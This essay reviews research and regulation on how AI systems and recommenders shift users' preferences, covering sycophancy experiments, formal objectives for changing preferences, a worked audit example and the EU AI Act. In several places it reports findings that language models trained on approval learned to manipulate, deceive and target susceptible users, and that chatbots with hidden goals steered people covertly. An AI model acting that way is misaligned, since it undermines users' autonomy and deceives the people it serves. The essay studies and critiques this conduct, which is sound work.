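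Studies of flattery also disagree about its effect on other decisions. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 800 people talked to a chatbot that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. The approving version left people less willing to repair a past conflict than the disapproving one did. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) that this comparison does not show how talking to a chatbot differs from deciding without one. In an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 1,099 people, an affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

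Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment included a group without a chatbot. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Participants first reported which way they were leaning, and the chatbot then offered 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom predicted that this flattery would push people apart. Instead, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than those in the group without it. Instructing the chatbot to flatter more had no significant effect on the gap.

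This is good evidence against the fear that ordinary flattery makes people's choices more extreme, but it does not show that their preferences withstand influence, because the ordinary chatbot changed their choices without anyone asking it to. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, this counts as influence even if it benefited people. Some of the change was probably learning, since the chatbot improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. But when someone decides how much to give away, the choice alone does not show whether they learned something or came to care more about the other person. The experiment also measured each decision only once, so it does not show whether the change lasted.

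### Changing or removing a recommender

The seven-week experiment on X showed that turning a feed's algorithm on can change people's opinions even if turning it off does not change them back. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that turning it on shifted opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction among the 1,206 participants who had started with a chronological feed. Among the 3,759 who had started with the algorithm, the effect of turning it off was 0.02 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party's supporters.

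In experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one also had no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, reports similar null results for two smaller changes: showing fewer posts from politically like-minded sources and showing fewer reshared posts.

An algorithm may have changed people's attitudes even if a study finds no change after removing it, because the earlier change may have persisted. This seems to have happened on X, although people who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from other users.

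Even if people's new attitudes persist, they might not keep them on their own. If people who had switched to X's algorithm had gone back to a chronological feed, they would still have seen posts from the accounts they had begun to follow, and their feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The new attitudes may therefore last only as long as the exposure does. To test this, researchers would have to remove the new accounts as well as the algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether became less politically polarised, which would fit this explanation.

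It is also hard to tell whether the shift on X was deliberate. The algorithm favoured posts that attracted many reactions, which could have moved people's politics as a by-product, but the researchers caution that the algorithm's effects may depend on the preferences of X's owner. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested changes that were openly deliberate, with 9,386 social media users. Four of its five ranking algorithms aimed to reduce polarisation, and it reports that ranking posts differently can reduce polarisation without reducing engagement.

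### Systems that learn whom to influence

Steering is harder to distinguish from by-products when training itself produces the steering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

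Simulated users have no preferences to change, so this result is about what systems learn to do, not how people respond. Later work with real people supports part of it. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. Choosing the best of at least 12 replies at each turn made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. But using information about the individual added only about 0.4 points on average, so real people may be harder to target than simulated ones.

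A small average effect could still hide a large effect on a few people. If a system shifted the preferences of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average shift would be 0.02 standard deviations. The covert steering study had a standard error of 0.018, so it would probably have missed such an effect. Researchers would have to look for it among people they had identified beforehand as susceptible, and check whether the system treated them differently.

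### A trial that would settle the question

Several existing experiments have most of the necessary parts, but none of these has all of them:

| Experiment | Steering system | Ordinary or neutral system | No AI system | Follow-up after use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | No, but one flattered users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No, but one flattered users more | Yes | Yes | No |
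| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | Yes | Yes, on another topic | No | Yes |

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to a system that steers their preferences, an ordinary system, or no system. The ordinary system must have no incentive to change people's preferences, as any test of stability in Farquhar and colleagues' sense requires. Researchers would measure everyone's preferences at the start, during use, and one month and several months after withdrawing both systems.

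Let $\bar y_S$, $\bar y_O$ and $\bar y_N$ be the average preference in the steered, ordinary and no-system groups at a given time. Then

$$\text{effect of steering} = \bar y_S - \bar y_O, \qquad \text{by-product of use} = \bar y_O - \bar y_N$$

Suppose the preference is the share of long articles that people choose, everyone starts at 70%, and the steering favours short videos. The results might be:

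| | After three months of use | A month after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Steering system | 40% | 55% |
| Ordinary system | 55% | 56% |
| No system | 60% | 60% |
| Effect of steering | −15 points | −1 point |
| By-product of use | −5 points | −4 points |

In this invented result, removing the incentive to steer would prevent three-quarters of the 20-point shift during use, but only a fifth of the 5-point shift that remained a month later. The first row matches Mara's figures, and the third matches those of similar people without her assistant. Without an ordinary system for comparison, nobody can tell how much of her 20-point gap came from steering.

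The trial should record real choices, stated preferences and beliefs separately. After each follow-up measurement, researchers could correct any false claims the system had made and then ask about people's preferences again. If a change in preference disappeared, it probably rested on those claims. The measurement should come before the correction because learning about the steering can itself change what people choose, as the book experiment showed.

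A group that uses no AI system would be hard to maintain. Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, so many participants would already be using an assistant. Researchers could pay them to stop, but giving up a daily habit might affect their preferences too.

Detecting small lasting effects would also require a very large trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, the covert steering study would have needed about 5,600 people in its main comparison instead of 2,566. If only a third of that effect remained after withdrawal, the study would have needed about 50,000 people to detect it. A smaller trial that found no effect could therefore rule out large lasting effects but not small ones.

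A trial that permanently changed what people want could cause the harm it was meant to study. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical choices partly to protect participants. Researchers could instead steer minor preferences, such as a taste for one kind of article over another, but people might give up such a taste more easily than a political conviction.

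## Can a definition prevent manipulation without preventing growth?

Even a perfect trial would show only how an AI system had changed people's preferences, not whether it should have. A developer still has to choose which preferences the system serves as those preferences change. Serving people's current preferences may stop them from outgrowing those preferences, while serving their future ones gives the system an incentive to influence what they will be.

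Carroll and colleagues (2024) compared eight objectives that a developer could choose. These included real-time reward, which scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, and the ban on all influence. Each of the eight either led to undesirable influence in some example or was so cautious that the system often did nothing.

### Serving the preferences people start with

A developer could measure what a person wants at the beginning and score everything that happens afterwards by that standard:

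$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_0}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \cdots + R_{\theta_0}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the person's state of mind at the start. The advantage is that the system cannot raise its score by changing the standard it is judged by.

This works for the original Bob, because the system never shows him conspiracy content. But suppose the developer takes the measurement after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist. The system then scores best by always showing him that content, and if he lost interest, it would draw him back in. Measuring again every month might not help, because Bob would give the same answer for as long as the system kept him a conspiracy theorist.

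Lock-in means keeping a person's present preferences in place when they would otherwise have changed for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues took the term from debates about whether advanced AI could freeze the values of a whole society, and applied it to one person using one system. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what a client wants. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

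A system can also lock someone into their current preferences by keeping them from experiences that would change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a player cares only about delivering finished soups, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot partner that serves her original preference has an incentive to keep her away from the onions, even when using one would earn the team more points.

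Serving someone's starting preferences can also push them away from those preferences. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. The best policy by his original preferences is to get him writing and keep him at it forever, but once he is a poet, every further step scores −10 by his new preferences. In another example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims for. He wants two units, so he drinks one, which scores −1 by his preferences. If the system makes him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three, he drinks two. That scores a perfect 0 by his original preferences but −5 by his new, anxious ones.

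Philosophers disagree about how much an ambition like Derek's should count once he has lost it. Parfit held that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Luper doubts Parfit's argument for this in *Past Desires and the Dead*. *Past Desires and Well-being* distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from desires that are not. If Derek wants to be a poet only for as long as he goes on wanting it, his ambition gives the assistant no reason to keep him writing once he hates it. If he wants to be a poet even if he later stops wanting it, the answer is less clear. The assistant would have to ask him which he wants before he started, because his score for being a poet could be the same in both cases.

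### How assistants could slow a whole society

Lock-in does not require a system that deliberately blocks anyone. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal assistant that keeps a record of their values. For a single user, leaving out the influence of other people, the model is

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

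Here $V$ is the user's values, $M$ is the assistant's record of them, and $E$ is the values that would best suit current conditions. The dots stand for rates of change. The assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength $\alpha$, the user adapts to conditions at rate $w$, and the assistant updates its record at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a constant speed, the user ends up behind them by

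$$\frac{1}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

steps. With the paper's default settings ($w = 0.05$ and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no pull. If the pull is five times as strong, the lag grows to 120 steps. If the pull stays at its default but the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag shrinks to 24.

Users may not notice that they are falling behind current conditions. Keswani and colleagues expect people to trust an AI system less if it misses legitimate changes in their moral preferences. But in the model, the assistant's record is always $1/\lambda$ steps behind the user, no matter how strong the pull is. People use the assistant as long as it seems to match them, so they can go on trusting it while both fall behind.

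Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull towards the past, so their model shows how much such a pull could matter, not whether real assistants have one. They also count fitting in with society as success, though they acknowledge that resisting society can be morally necessary. If a society were becoming crueller, a person 40 steps behind it might be better for the delay. And an assistant that updates quickly follows whatever its user comes to want, including anything the assistant has led her to want.

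### Serving the preferences people end with

The opposite choice is to score the whole course of events by the person's final preferences, replacing $\theta_0$ in the formula with $\theta_H$. The argument for this is that people often judge better with time and experience.

But this objective doesn't limit influence, because the system can change the person doing the judging. Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scored higher than doing nothing only from the third step. Here it scores higher immediately. Showing him the content once changes him, and the changed Bob scores it at +100, whereas the original Bob scores doing nothing at +10.

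In Derek's case, the best policy is to push him into poetry, keep him there until the last step, and then stop. His old ambition returns in time for the final evaluation, so all the unhappy years are judged by that ambition and count as a success.

Carroll and colleagues think that standard chatbot training resembles this objective, which would help explain why chatbots flatter.

### Compromises

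A system could instead score events by the preferences the person would probably have had without its influence. This allows people to grow, but gives the system no credit for helping them grow further. In an invented example, a pupil has a 30% chance of coming to love novels without a tutor. A lesson on a novel is worth +10 to someone who loves novels and −5 to someone who doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0 to both. The lesson's expected score is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5, so the tutor doesn't teach it. Even if lessons would raise the pupil's chance of loving novels to 90%, the calculation would still use 30%.

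A developer who is confident about which preferences are right could serve only those, such as what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Carroll and colleagues have no objection to this if the chosen preferences lead to good behaviour, but choosing them is a moral decision. Nobody can measure such idealised preferences directly. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed judging things as an ideal observer would, thought that this observer would have to be omniscient. Choosing one standard also doesn't guarantee that the person will keep to it. For example, a developer who privileged Derek's ambition would still turn him into someone who rejects it.

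The table shows the best policy for Bob, Derek and Diana under five of the objectives. Diana is too tired to want a nudge to exercise but would be glad of it afterwards. Bob starts with his original preferences.

| Preferences the system serves | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those of each moment | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing | Nudge |
| Those at the start | Do nothing | Push into poetry | Do nothing |
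| Those at the end | Show conspiracy content | Push into poetry until the last step | Nudge |
| Those they would have had anyway | Do nothing | Push into poetry | Do nothing |
| Those of each moment, with no influence allowed | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Only the ban on influence spares both Bob and Derek, and it does so by leaving everyone alone, including Diana.

Mara's case has no obvious answer either. An assistant that served her starting preferences could have gained by keeping her at 70% long articles, even though similar people without an assistant fell to 60%, perhaps for good reasons. An assistant that served her later preferences could count 40% as a success because she was content. An assistant that served the preferences she would have had without it would aim for 60%, whether or not the people who fell to 60% had changed for the better.

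### Acting only if no version of the person objects

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward to expect from the policy if the state of mind $\theta$ scores every step, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing. The system may act only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person may come to have. Suppose there are two, and the totals are:

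| Policy | By earlier preferences | By later preferences | Unambiguously desirable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| A | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 8 | −1 | No |

B has a higher sum than A (7 versus 4), but it fails because it is a small loss under the person's later preferences. If B were the only alternative to inaction, the system would do nothing.

An advantage of this rule is that the earlier and later scores don't have to be on the same scale. If the later scores were ten times as large, A would total 13 and B −2, so a developer who chose by total score would switch from B to A. Under the rule, A passes and B fails on either scale.

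Kanwal and Tran criticize the rule because inaction always satisfies it, but they overlook that Carroll and colleagues also require the policy to be efficient. A policy is efficient if no other permitted policy is at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. Inaction is inefficient in the example because A is better by both the earlier and the later preferences, so the system has to choose A.

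Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. An AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system promoted, but the cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. Inaction is therefore not efficient, and the system has to intervene. Both careers are efficient, however, and Carroll and colleagues break such ties arbitrarily. Taylor might reasonably object to having a career chosen that way.

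Kanwal and Tran are still right that the rule is very cautious. It selects inaction for Bob, Derek and Diana. A real person could also end up with any of far more than two sets of preferences, and a policy must be acceptable under every one. If a policy had an independent 95% chance of being acceptable under each set, it would be acceptable under all of them 36% of the time with 20 sets and 0.6% of the time with 100. One person's possible preferences usually have much in common, so the real odds would be better, but they would still fall as the number of sets grew.

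Some of these vetoes are hard to justify. The rule counts every state of mind the system could bring about, including those only manipulation could produce. Suppose the system could show Bob accurate news reports, which the original Bob would score at 5 points above inaction and the conspiracy theorist at 5 points below. The rule forbids the reports because the system could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if he never becomes one. The more ways a system has to manipulate people, the less good the rule may allow it to do. A developer could exclude the manipulated versions of Bob, but would first have to decide which changes count as manipulation, a decision the rule was meant to avoid.

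### The harm of blocking change

Ammann argues that preventing legitimate change can be a harm in itself. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, even if everyone's existing preferences remained satisfied. It would expose people to arbitrary power and take away their ability to shape their own lives. Ammann also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people need the liberty to keep changing their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

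This is a strong argument against a system that locks people in, like the robot that guards the onions, but a weaker one against a system that merely declines to help, because people can still grow without its help. That difference shrinks as people rely on AI systems for more of their decisions. Ammann imagines George, who asks an assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant matches its suggestions to the values he already has, he may never come across anything he would have learned to value.

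Ammann's explanation builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. Once people express a value as an explicit measure, they tend to stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out. School grades, for instance, can crowd out curiosity. An AI system that optimises such a measure makes this worse. A recruiter reading applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the company has been looking for the wrong things, but a system that filters by the existing criteria would have rejected that candidate before the recruiter saw the application.

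One reader objected that people don't want their most basic values to change at all, and that only the values that serve those should be open to revision. The reader conceded that people don't distinguish well between the two kinds. An assistant that tried to protect only basic values would therefore often have to guess which ones they were.

Growth is also hard to define. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, describes a paradox about people who try to acquire new values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person is only working out who she already was, but if they don't, the change doesn't seem to be her own doing. Callard's solution is that what a person does now can depend on a value she is still trying to acquire.

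Daniel, the man in Ammann's example who fell asleep at a jazz concert but suspected he was missing something, fits this description. If a developer recorded only how much he enjoyed each concert, the early ones would score badly by his starting preferences, and unambiguous desirability could forbid an assistant from booking them. If the developer also recorded his wish to understand jazz, the concerts might pass. Whether the rule blocks growth depends partly on what the scores include.

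### The same numbers for harm and help

The most serious objection to all these objectives is that the same formal model can describe either harmful influence or welcome help, depending on the story it represents. Bob's and Diana's cases share a formal model, so no rule that uses only that model can both leave Bob alone and nudge Diana.

Giving weight to both earlier and later preferences does not solve this. As Tomašev and colleagues note, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people whose values change should choose by a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. Let $p$ be the weight on the original preferences and $1 - p$ the weight on the changed ones. Showing Bob conspiracy content then scores $100 - 200p$ per step, and doing nothing scores $110p - 100$. Doing nothing scores higher only if $p$ is above about 0.65. Because Diana's numbers are the same, any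 weight that protects Bob also leaves her on the couch. A developer could use different weights for Bob and Diana, but could not tell from the numbers who should get which.

One reply is that the model leaves out relevant facts about what each person wanted. Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted it to push her, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that their objection depends partly on such omissions. They also note that their formalism cannot directly express preferences about moving from one state of mind to another, and they suggest adding them.

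Suppose the original Bob scored the change itself at −1,000 and the tired Diana scored hers at +200. A system that served their starting preferences could give Diana a single nudge, which would score −100 + 200 = 100, compared with 10 for doing nothing. It would still never show Bob conspiracy content.

Adding this information is difficult. Carroll and colleagues doubt that developers could obtain everything relevant from people, especially as scores. Written statements can be ambiguous. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that people often use political slogans when they describe their values in their own words. "Family Values" might sum up a considered position on child welfare or just show which side someone is on. However much detail a developer adds, two cases that call for different treatment might still share the same description.

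The objection therefore rules out a universal formula that tells manipulation from education using only people's scores and how their states of mind change. The two may still be distinguishable, because people often tell them apart using facts that such a formula omits. The labelling rules in *Who's in Charge?* use such facts. They treat a change of position as genuine moral learning if the user reflected on the AI system's view, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the result authentically represents their values. Influence could produce that feeling, but a reviewer can look for evidence of reflection in the conversation.

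Developers can also choose a standard for one purpose at a time. The maker of an exercise app could decide that the energised Diana's preferences count, say so, and let people who disagree use another app. This is much harder for a general assistant or a social media feed, which may influence the same person's hobbies, travel plans and politics.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive account of the best policy exists when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic. They point out that people help each other in acceptable ways without such an account. Similarly, societies hold elections even though researchers have proved that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

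## From a definition to limits on what an AI system may do

Regulators and developers can limit AI influence without a perfect theory of preference change. But they have to specify what a system may not do and how an outsider could find out whether it did. The accounts of stability support different kinds of limit:

| Limit | Account behind it | What someone must measure | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
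| Remove the incentive to influence | Resistance to side effects | How training scores the system, and whether preferences withstand accidents | An inspector with access to training |
| Cap induced change | Closeness to a baseline | Preferences with and without the system | Anyone able to assign people at random |
| Require prior consent | Endorsement | What people knew and agreed to | Users, or a reviewer who surveys them |
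| Ban particular strategies | Legitimacy of the process | What the system did and what the person knew | A reviewer with the system's logs |

Persistence alone doesn't support a limit, because retesting a preference doesn't show what caused it to change. It can still help decide how long an auditor should wait before measuring, or how seriously to treat a change.

### Complying without ceasing to steer

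An inspector can check whether training rewards a system for changing people without surveying users. Removing that reward can add little to training time. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, scoring recommenders as if users' preferences had followed a default course added less than 15%. But a company can restore the incentive when it chooses which version to release. Suppose it trains ten versions of a news app, none of which was rewarded for changing readers, then tries each on real readers for three months and keeps the one they use most. That version may well be the one that happened to change its readers most. An inspector would therefore have to examine how the company chooses between versions, as well as how it trains them.

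A cap on induced change covers only the preferences that someone measures. If the auditor tests only readers' taste for long articles, the app can still steer their politics. A company can also exploit the timing of audits. If each quarterly audit measures change from readers' preferences at the start of that quarter, an app that causes a 4-point shift every quarter stays under a 5-point cap each time but moves readers 16 points in a year.

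A record of consent is hard to interpret. A company could state in its terms of service that the assistant "may develop your interests", and nearly everyone would accept without reading it. It could also let the assistant ask for consent after months of use, when the assistant may have already influenced the answer. A stricter rule would require the company to ask before use, name the kind of change it expects and let people withdraw. A reviewer could then survey users about what they thought they had agreed to.

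If a rule bans deception or exploiting weaknesses, a reviewer can look for violations in logs. However, an assistant can steer someone with true statements alone. It might steer a user toward videos by mentioning the length of every long article and the good reviews of every video. No single message would break the rule, so the reviewer would have to look for the pattern across hundreds of messages.

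### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a regulator wants to audit Mara's assistant under a cap. The rule is that over three months, an assistant may not reduce people's reading of long articles by more than 5 percentage points on average if they said beforehand that they did not want to read less. The regulator settles the details in advance and publishes them:

- **Preference:** the share of long articles a person picks in 50 choices between an article and a video. The choices take place on the auditor's own website, so the assistant does not control what is on offer.
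- **Comparison group:** 2,000 volunteers who have never used the assistant and do not want to read less. A random half receive it, and the others wait until the audit is over.
- **Distance:** the average change in one group minus the average change in the other. The auditor counts everyone in their original group, even if they stop using the assistant.
- **Period:** three months of use, with another measurement a month after withdrawal for information only.
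- **Threshold:** 5 points. No calculation produces this number. The regulator has to decide how much unwanted change is tolerable.

The regulator also decides how to treat uncertainty. The assistant fails if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 5 points and passes if the whole interval is below 5. Otherwise the audit is inconclusive, and the regulator has to recruit more people.

Both groups start at 70%. After three months, the people with the assistant pick long articles 52% of the time and the others 60%. The induced change is

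$$(52 - 70) - (60 - 70) = -8 \text{ points}$$

Individual changes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The standard error of the difference is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{1000} + \frac{20^2}{1000}} \approx 0.89$$

The margin of error is 1.96 times this, or about 1.8 points, so the assistant reduced the share by between 6.2 and 9.8 points. The whole interval is above 5, so the assistant fails.

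The audit is good evidence that the assistant changed its users as a group, but individual changes vary too much to show how much of Mara's 30-point fall the assistant caused.

### Reversing the verdict

The same assistant can get a different verdict if the auditor changes one of these decisions:

| Change to the audit | Estimated fall | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 6.2 to 9.8 | Fails |
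| 50 people in each group | 8 points | 0 to 16 | Undecided |
| Comparison with users of a rival assistant | 2 points | 0.2 to 3.8 | Passes |
| Measurement a month after withdrawal | 3 points | 1.2 to 4.8 | Passes |
| Comparison with users' own starting shares | 18 points | 16.8 to 19.2 | Fails |

With 50 people in each group, the estimate is the same but the margin of error is about 8 points. If the assistant stays on the market until someone demonstrates a breach, small audits benefit the company, because the regulator would need about 700 people in each group for an 80% chance of catching an assistant that causes an 8-point fall. If the company must instead show that the change is below 5 points, a small audit makes it harder to pass. Even if its assistant had no effect, the company would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. A large company could easily afford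 that, but a small one might not be able to.

The rival assistant is a convenient baseline. In this invented case, the share fell to 54% among 1,000 people who received the rival at random, so Mara's assistant looks almost harmless by comparison. If every assistant reduces reading by about the same amount, they would all pass this test, and a company could still defend it as the industry standard. Using the starting shares as the baseline is too strict, because it counts the 10-point drop that would have happened anyway as the assistant's effect. Even an assistant with no effect would fail.

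Measuring a month after withdrawal shows how much of the change lasted, and someone who cares only about lasting change could reasonably choose that measure. But most people would keep using the assistant, so the 8-point figure describes their situation better.

A short audit can also make a method look successful when users' preferences would drift more later. Farquhar and colleagues tested an older method that moved recommenders to new groups of users at every step. Preferences drifted less at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but the method eventually made the recommendations more accurate, and the drift increased.

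### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act does not use a cap of this kind. Its rule on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
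- The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

This paragraph of the Act is broader than the 2021 draft that Franklin and colleagues cited. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the draft covered subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament sought to add manipulative and deceptive ones. The EU amended the Act again in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows new bans on certain sexual images but no change to that paragraph.

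An authority applying the rule has to identify a technique, a distorted decision and a significant harm, but not a change in preferences. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how it interprets each condition. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word, as the Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

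The Commission can treat a technique as manipulative even if nobody intended it to manipulate. It accepts that a system may learn to manipulate from its training data or from human feedback, and cites the 2023 paper on manipulation by Carroll, Chan and colleagues. But it makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against likely significant harm. This exception resembles the distinction between a control incentive and a side effect, and has a similar weakness, because incidental influence can affect people just as much.

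The third condition contains a baseline, since it refers to a decision that people would not otherwise have taken. The baseline applies to a decision, not a preference, and the authority doesn't need a comparison group to estimate it. The Commission borrows from consumer law, under which officials judge how an average person would typically react. They need to show only that an effect is likely, not that the practice affected a particular percentage of people. If the manipulation is highly personalised, they may consider specific individuals instead.

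The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically qualifies. Persistence therefore matters in the law, but as a property of the harm.

Mara's assistant failed the audit but would probably be lawful under this rule, because the audit did not identify any technique and picking fewer long articles is hard to describe as significant harm. Conversely, a practice that leaves preferences stable could well be illegal. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to carry out a scam. The victim wanted to help her family before the call and still wants to afterwards.

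The Commission comes closer to preference change with its example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. But it bases the case for a ban on harms such as suicidal behaviour, not on how much users have come to want the app.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. The customer who is lonely at two in the morning does not obviously fit any of these categories. A case under Article 5(1)(a) might be easier, because the Commission counts exploiting psychological vulnerabilities and situational factors among manipulative techniques. But an overpriced purchase would still have to cause her significant harm.

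A company could also stay within the law by steering people openly and gently. The prohibition does not cover what the Commission calls lawful persuasion, which Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy. An assistant that disclosed that it favors short videos and politely recommended them every day might qualify as lawful persuasion, even if its users' tastes changed over the following year.

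National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission argues that authorities should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

It is hard to judge so soon whether the ban works in practice. It has applied since February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the enforcement rules. Most member states that took part in its consultation saw no need yet to change the list of prohibitions, largely because nobody had experience of enforcing it. Other respondents raised concerns about addictive design and companion chatbots. The Commission thinks the most harmful cases may already be illegal and plans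 to keep monitoring both issues.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to regulating effects. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their algorithms and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. An audit like the one above could be evidence in that assessment.

### A developer's own rule

Developers can also set limits for themselves. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits to not allowing its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour.

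The commitment is broader than Article 5(1)(a) in that it does not require significant harm. A campaign that used a model to manipulate thousands of voters would break it even if no individual voter suffered. But its wording concerns what people use the models for, and it sets no baseline or threshold. If a chatbot's ordinary warmth made users want more AI companionship, as in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, nobody would have used the model for manipulation. The chatbot would arguably have undermined users' autonomy, but the commitment doesn't specify how to test that.

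Outsiders can test whether a model refuses to write manipulative messages, but they can't easily find out how a year of use affects what people want, because the company controls who gets which version and holds the records. A company's promise about such effects would be more credible if it let independent researchers run randomised trials and publish the results.

### Forbidden techniques or measured effects

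Reviewers can apply rules against techniques without a definition of stability. If they find a lie in the logs, they don't have to know what the user would have wanted without it. Such rules can protect a single person and can take effect before any harm is done. Engineers also know in advance what to avoid, whereas under a cap they learn that they have gone too far only after months of measurement.

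Small effects are also expensive to measure. The covert political steering that Velez and colleagues tested moved attitudes so little that a study would need thousands of participants to detect it reliably. A reviewer reading the assistant's hidden instructions would have found the steering quickly.

The case for measuring effects is that people can be steered by methods nobody thought to prohibit. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, a chatbot with a hidden goal steered people about as effectively without a list of psychological tactics as with one. It may have used similar tactics without being given them, so a broad ban on manipulation could still have covered it, though a ban on only the listed tactics might not have. Preference changes that are by-products of a system's normal work are even harder to prevent by banning methods. In the simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, accurate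 recommendations were enough to narrow users' tastes, and no sensible rule would ban accuracy.

But a cap on effects restricts a good tutor as much as a bad one unless somebody decides which changes are welcome. The audit avoided this problem by including only people who did not want to read less. That worked because the preference was simple and people had an opinion about it, but they would not have an opinion about most of the preferences that a general assistant affects.

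The two kinds of rule work better together. A measured effect would give the regulator a reason to investigate, and a penalty would usually depend on the techniques used. After the failed audit, the regulator could examine what the assistant had shown its users. If the assistant had hidden long articles from people who asked for them, the regulator could penalise the company. If it had offered plenty of long articles and described them honestly, the company might only have to tell users about the 8-point effect and offer a setting that counteracts it.

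Critics could object that this lets a harmful by-product continue. They would be right about serious harms, for which a regulator might need a firm cap. But a cap on a moderate shift in reading habits would also prevent a change that people might accept once they knew about it.

Not every system needs an audit. Kanwal and Tran propose that requirements increase with a system's influence, and that simpler methods may be enough where influence is limited and temporary. A spelling checker could reasonably be exempt, but not an assistant that someone consults every day for years. But a regulator may not know how much influence a system has until someone has measured it.

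### What users can do for themselves

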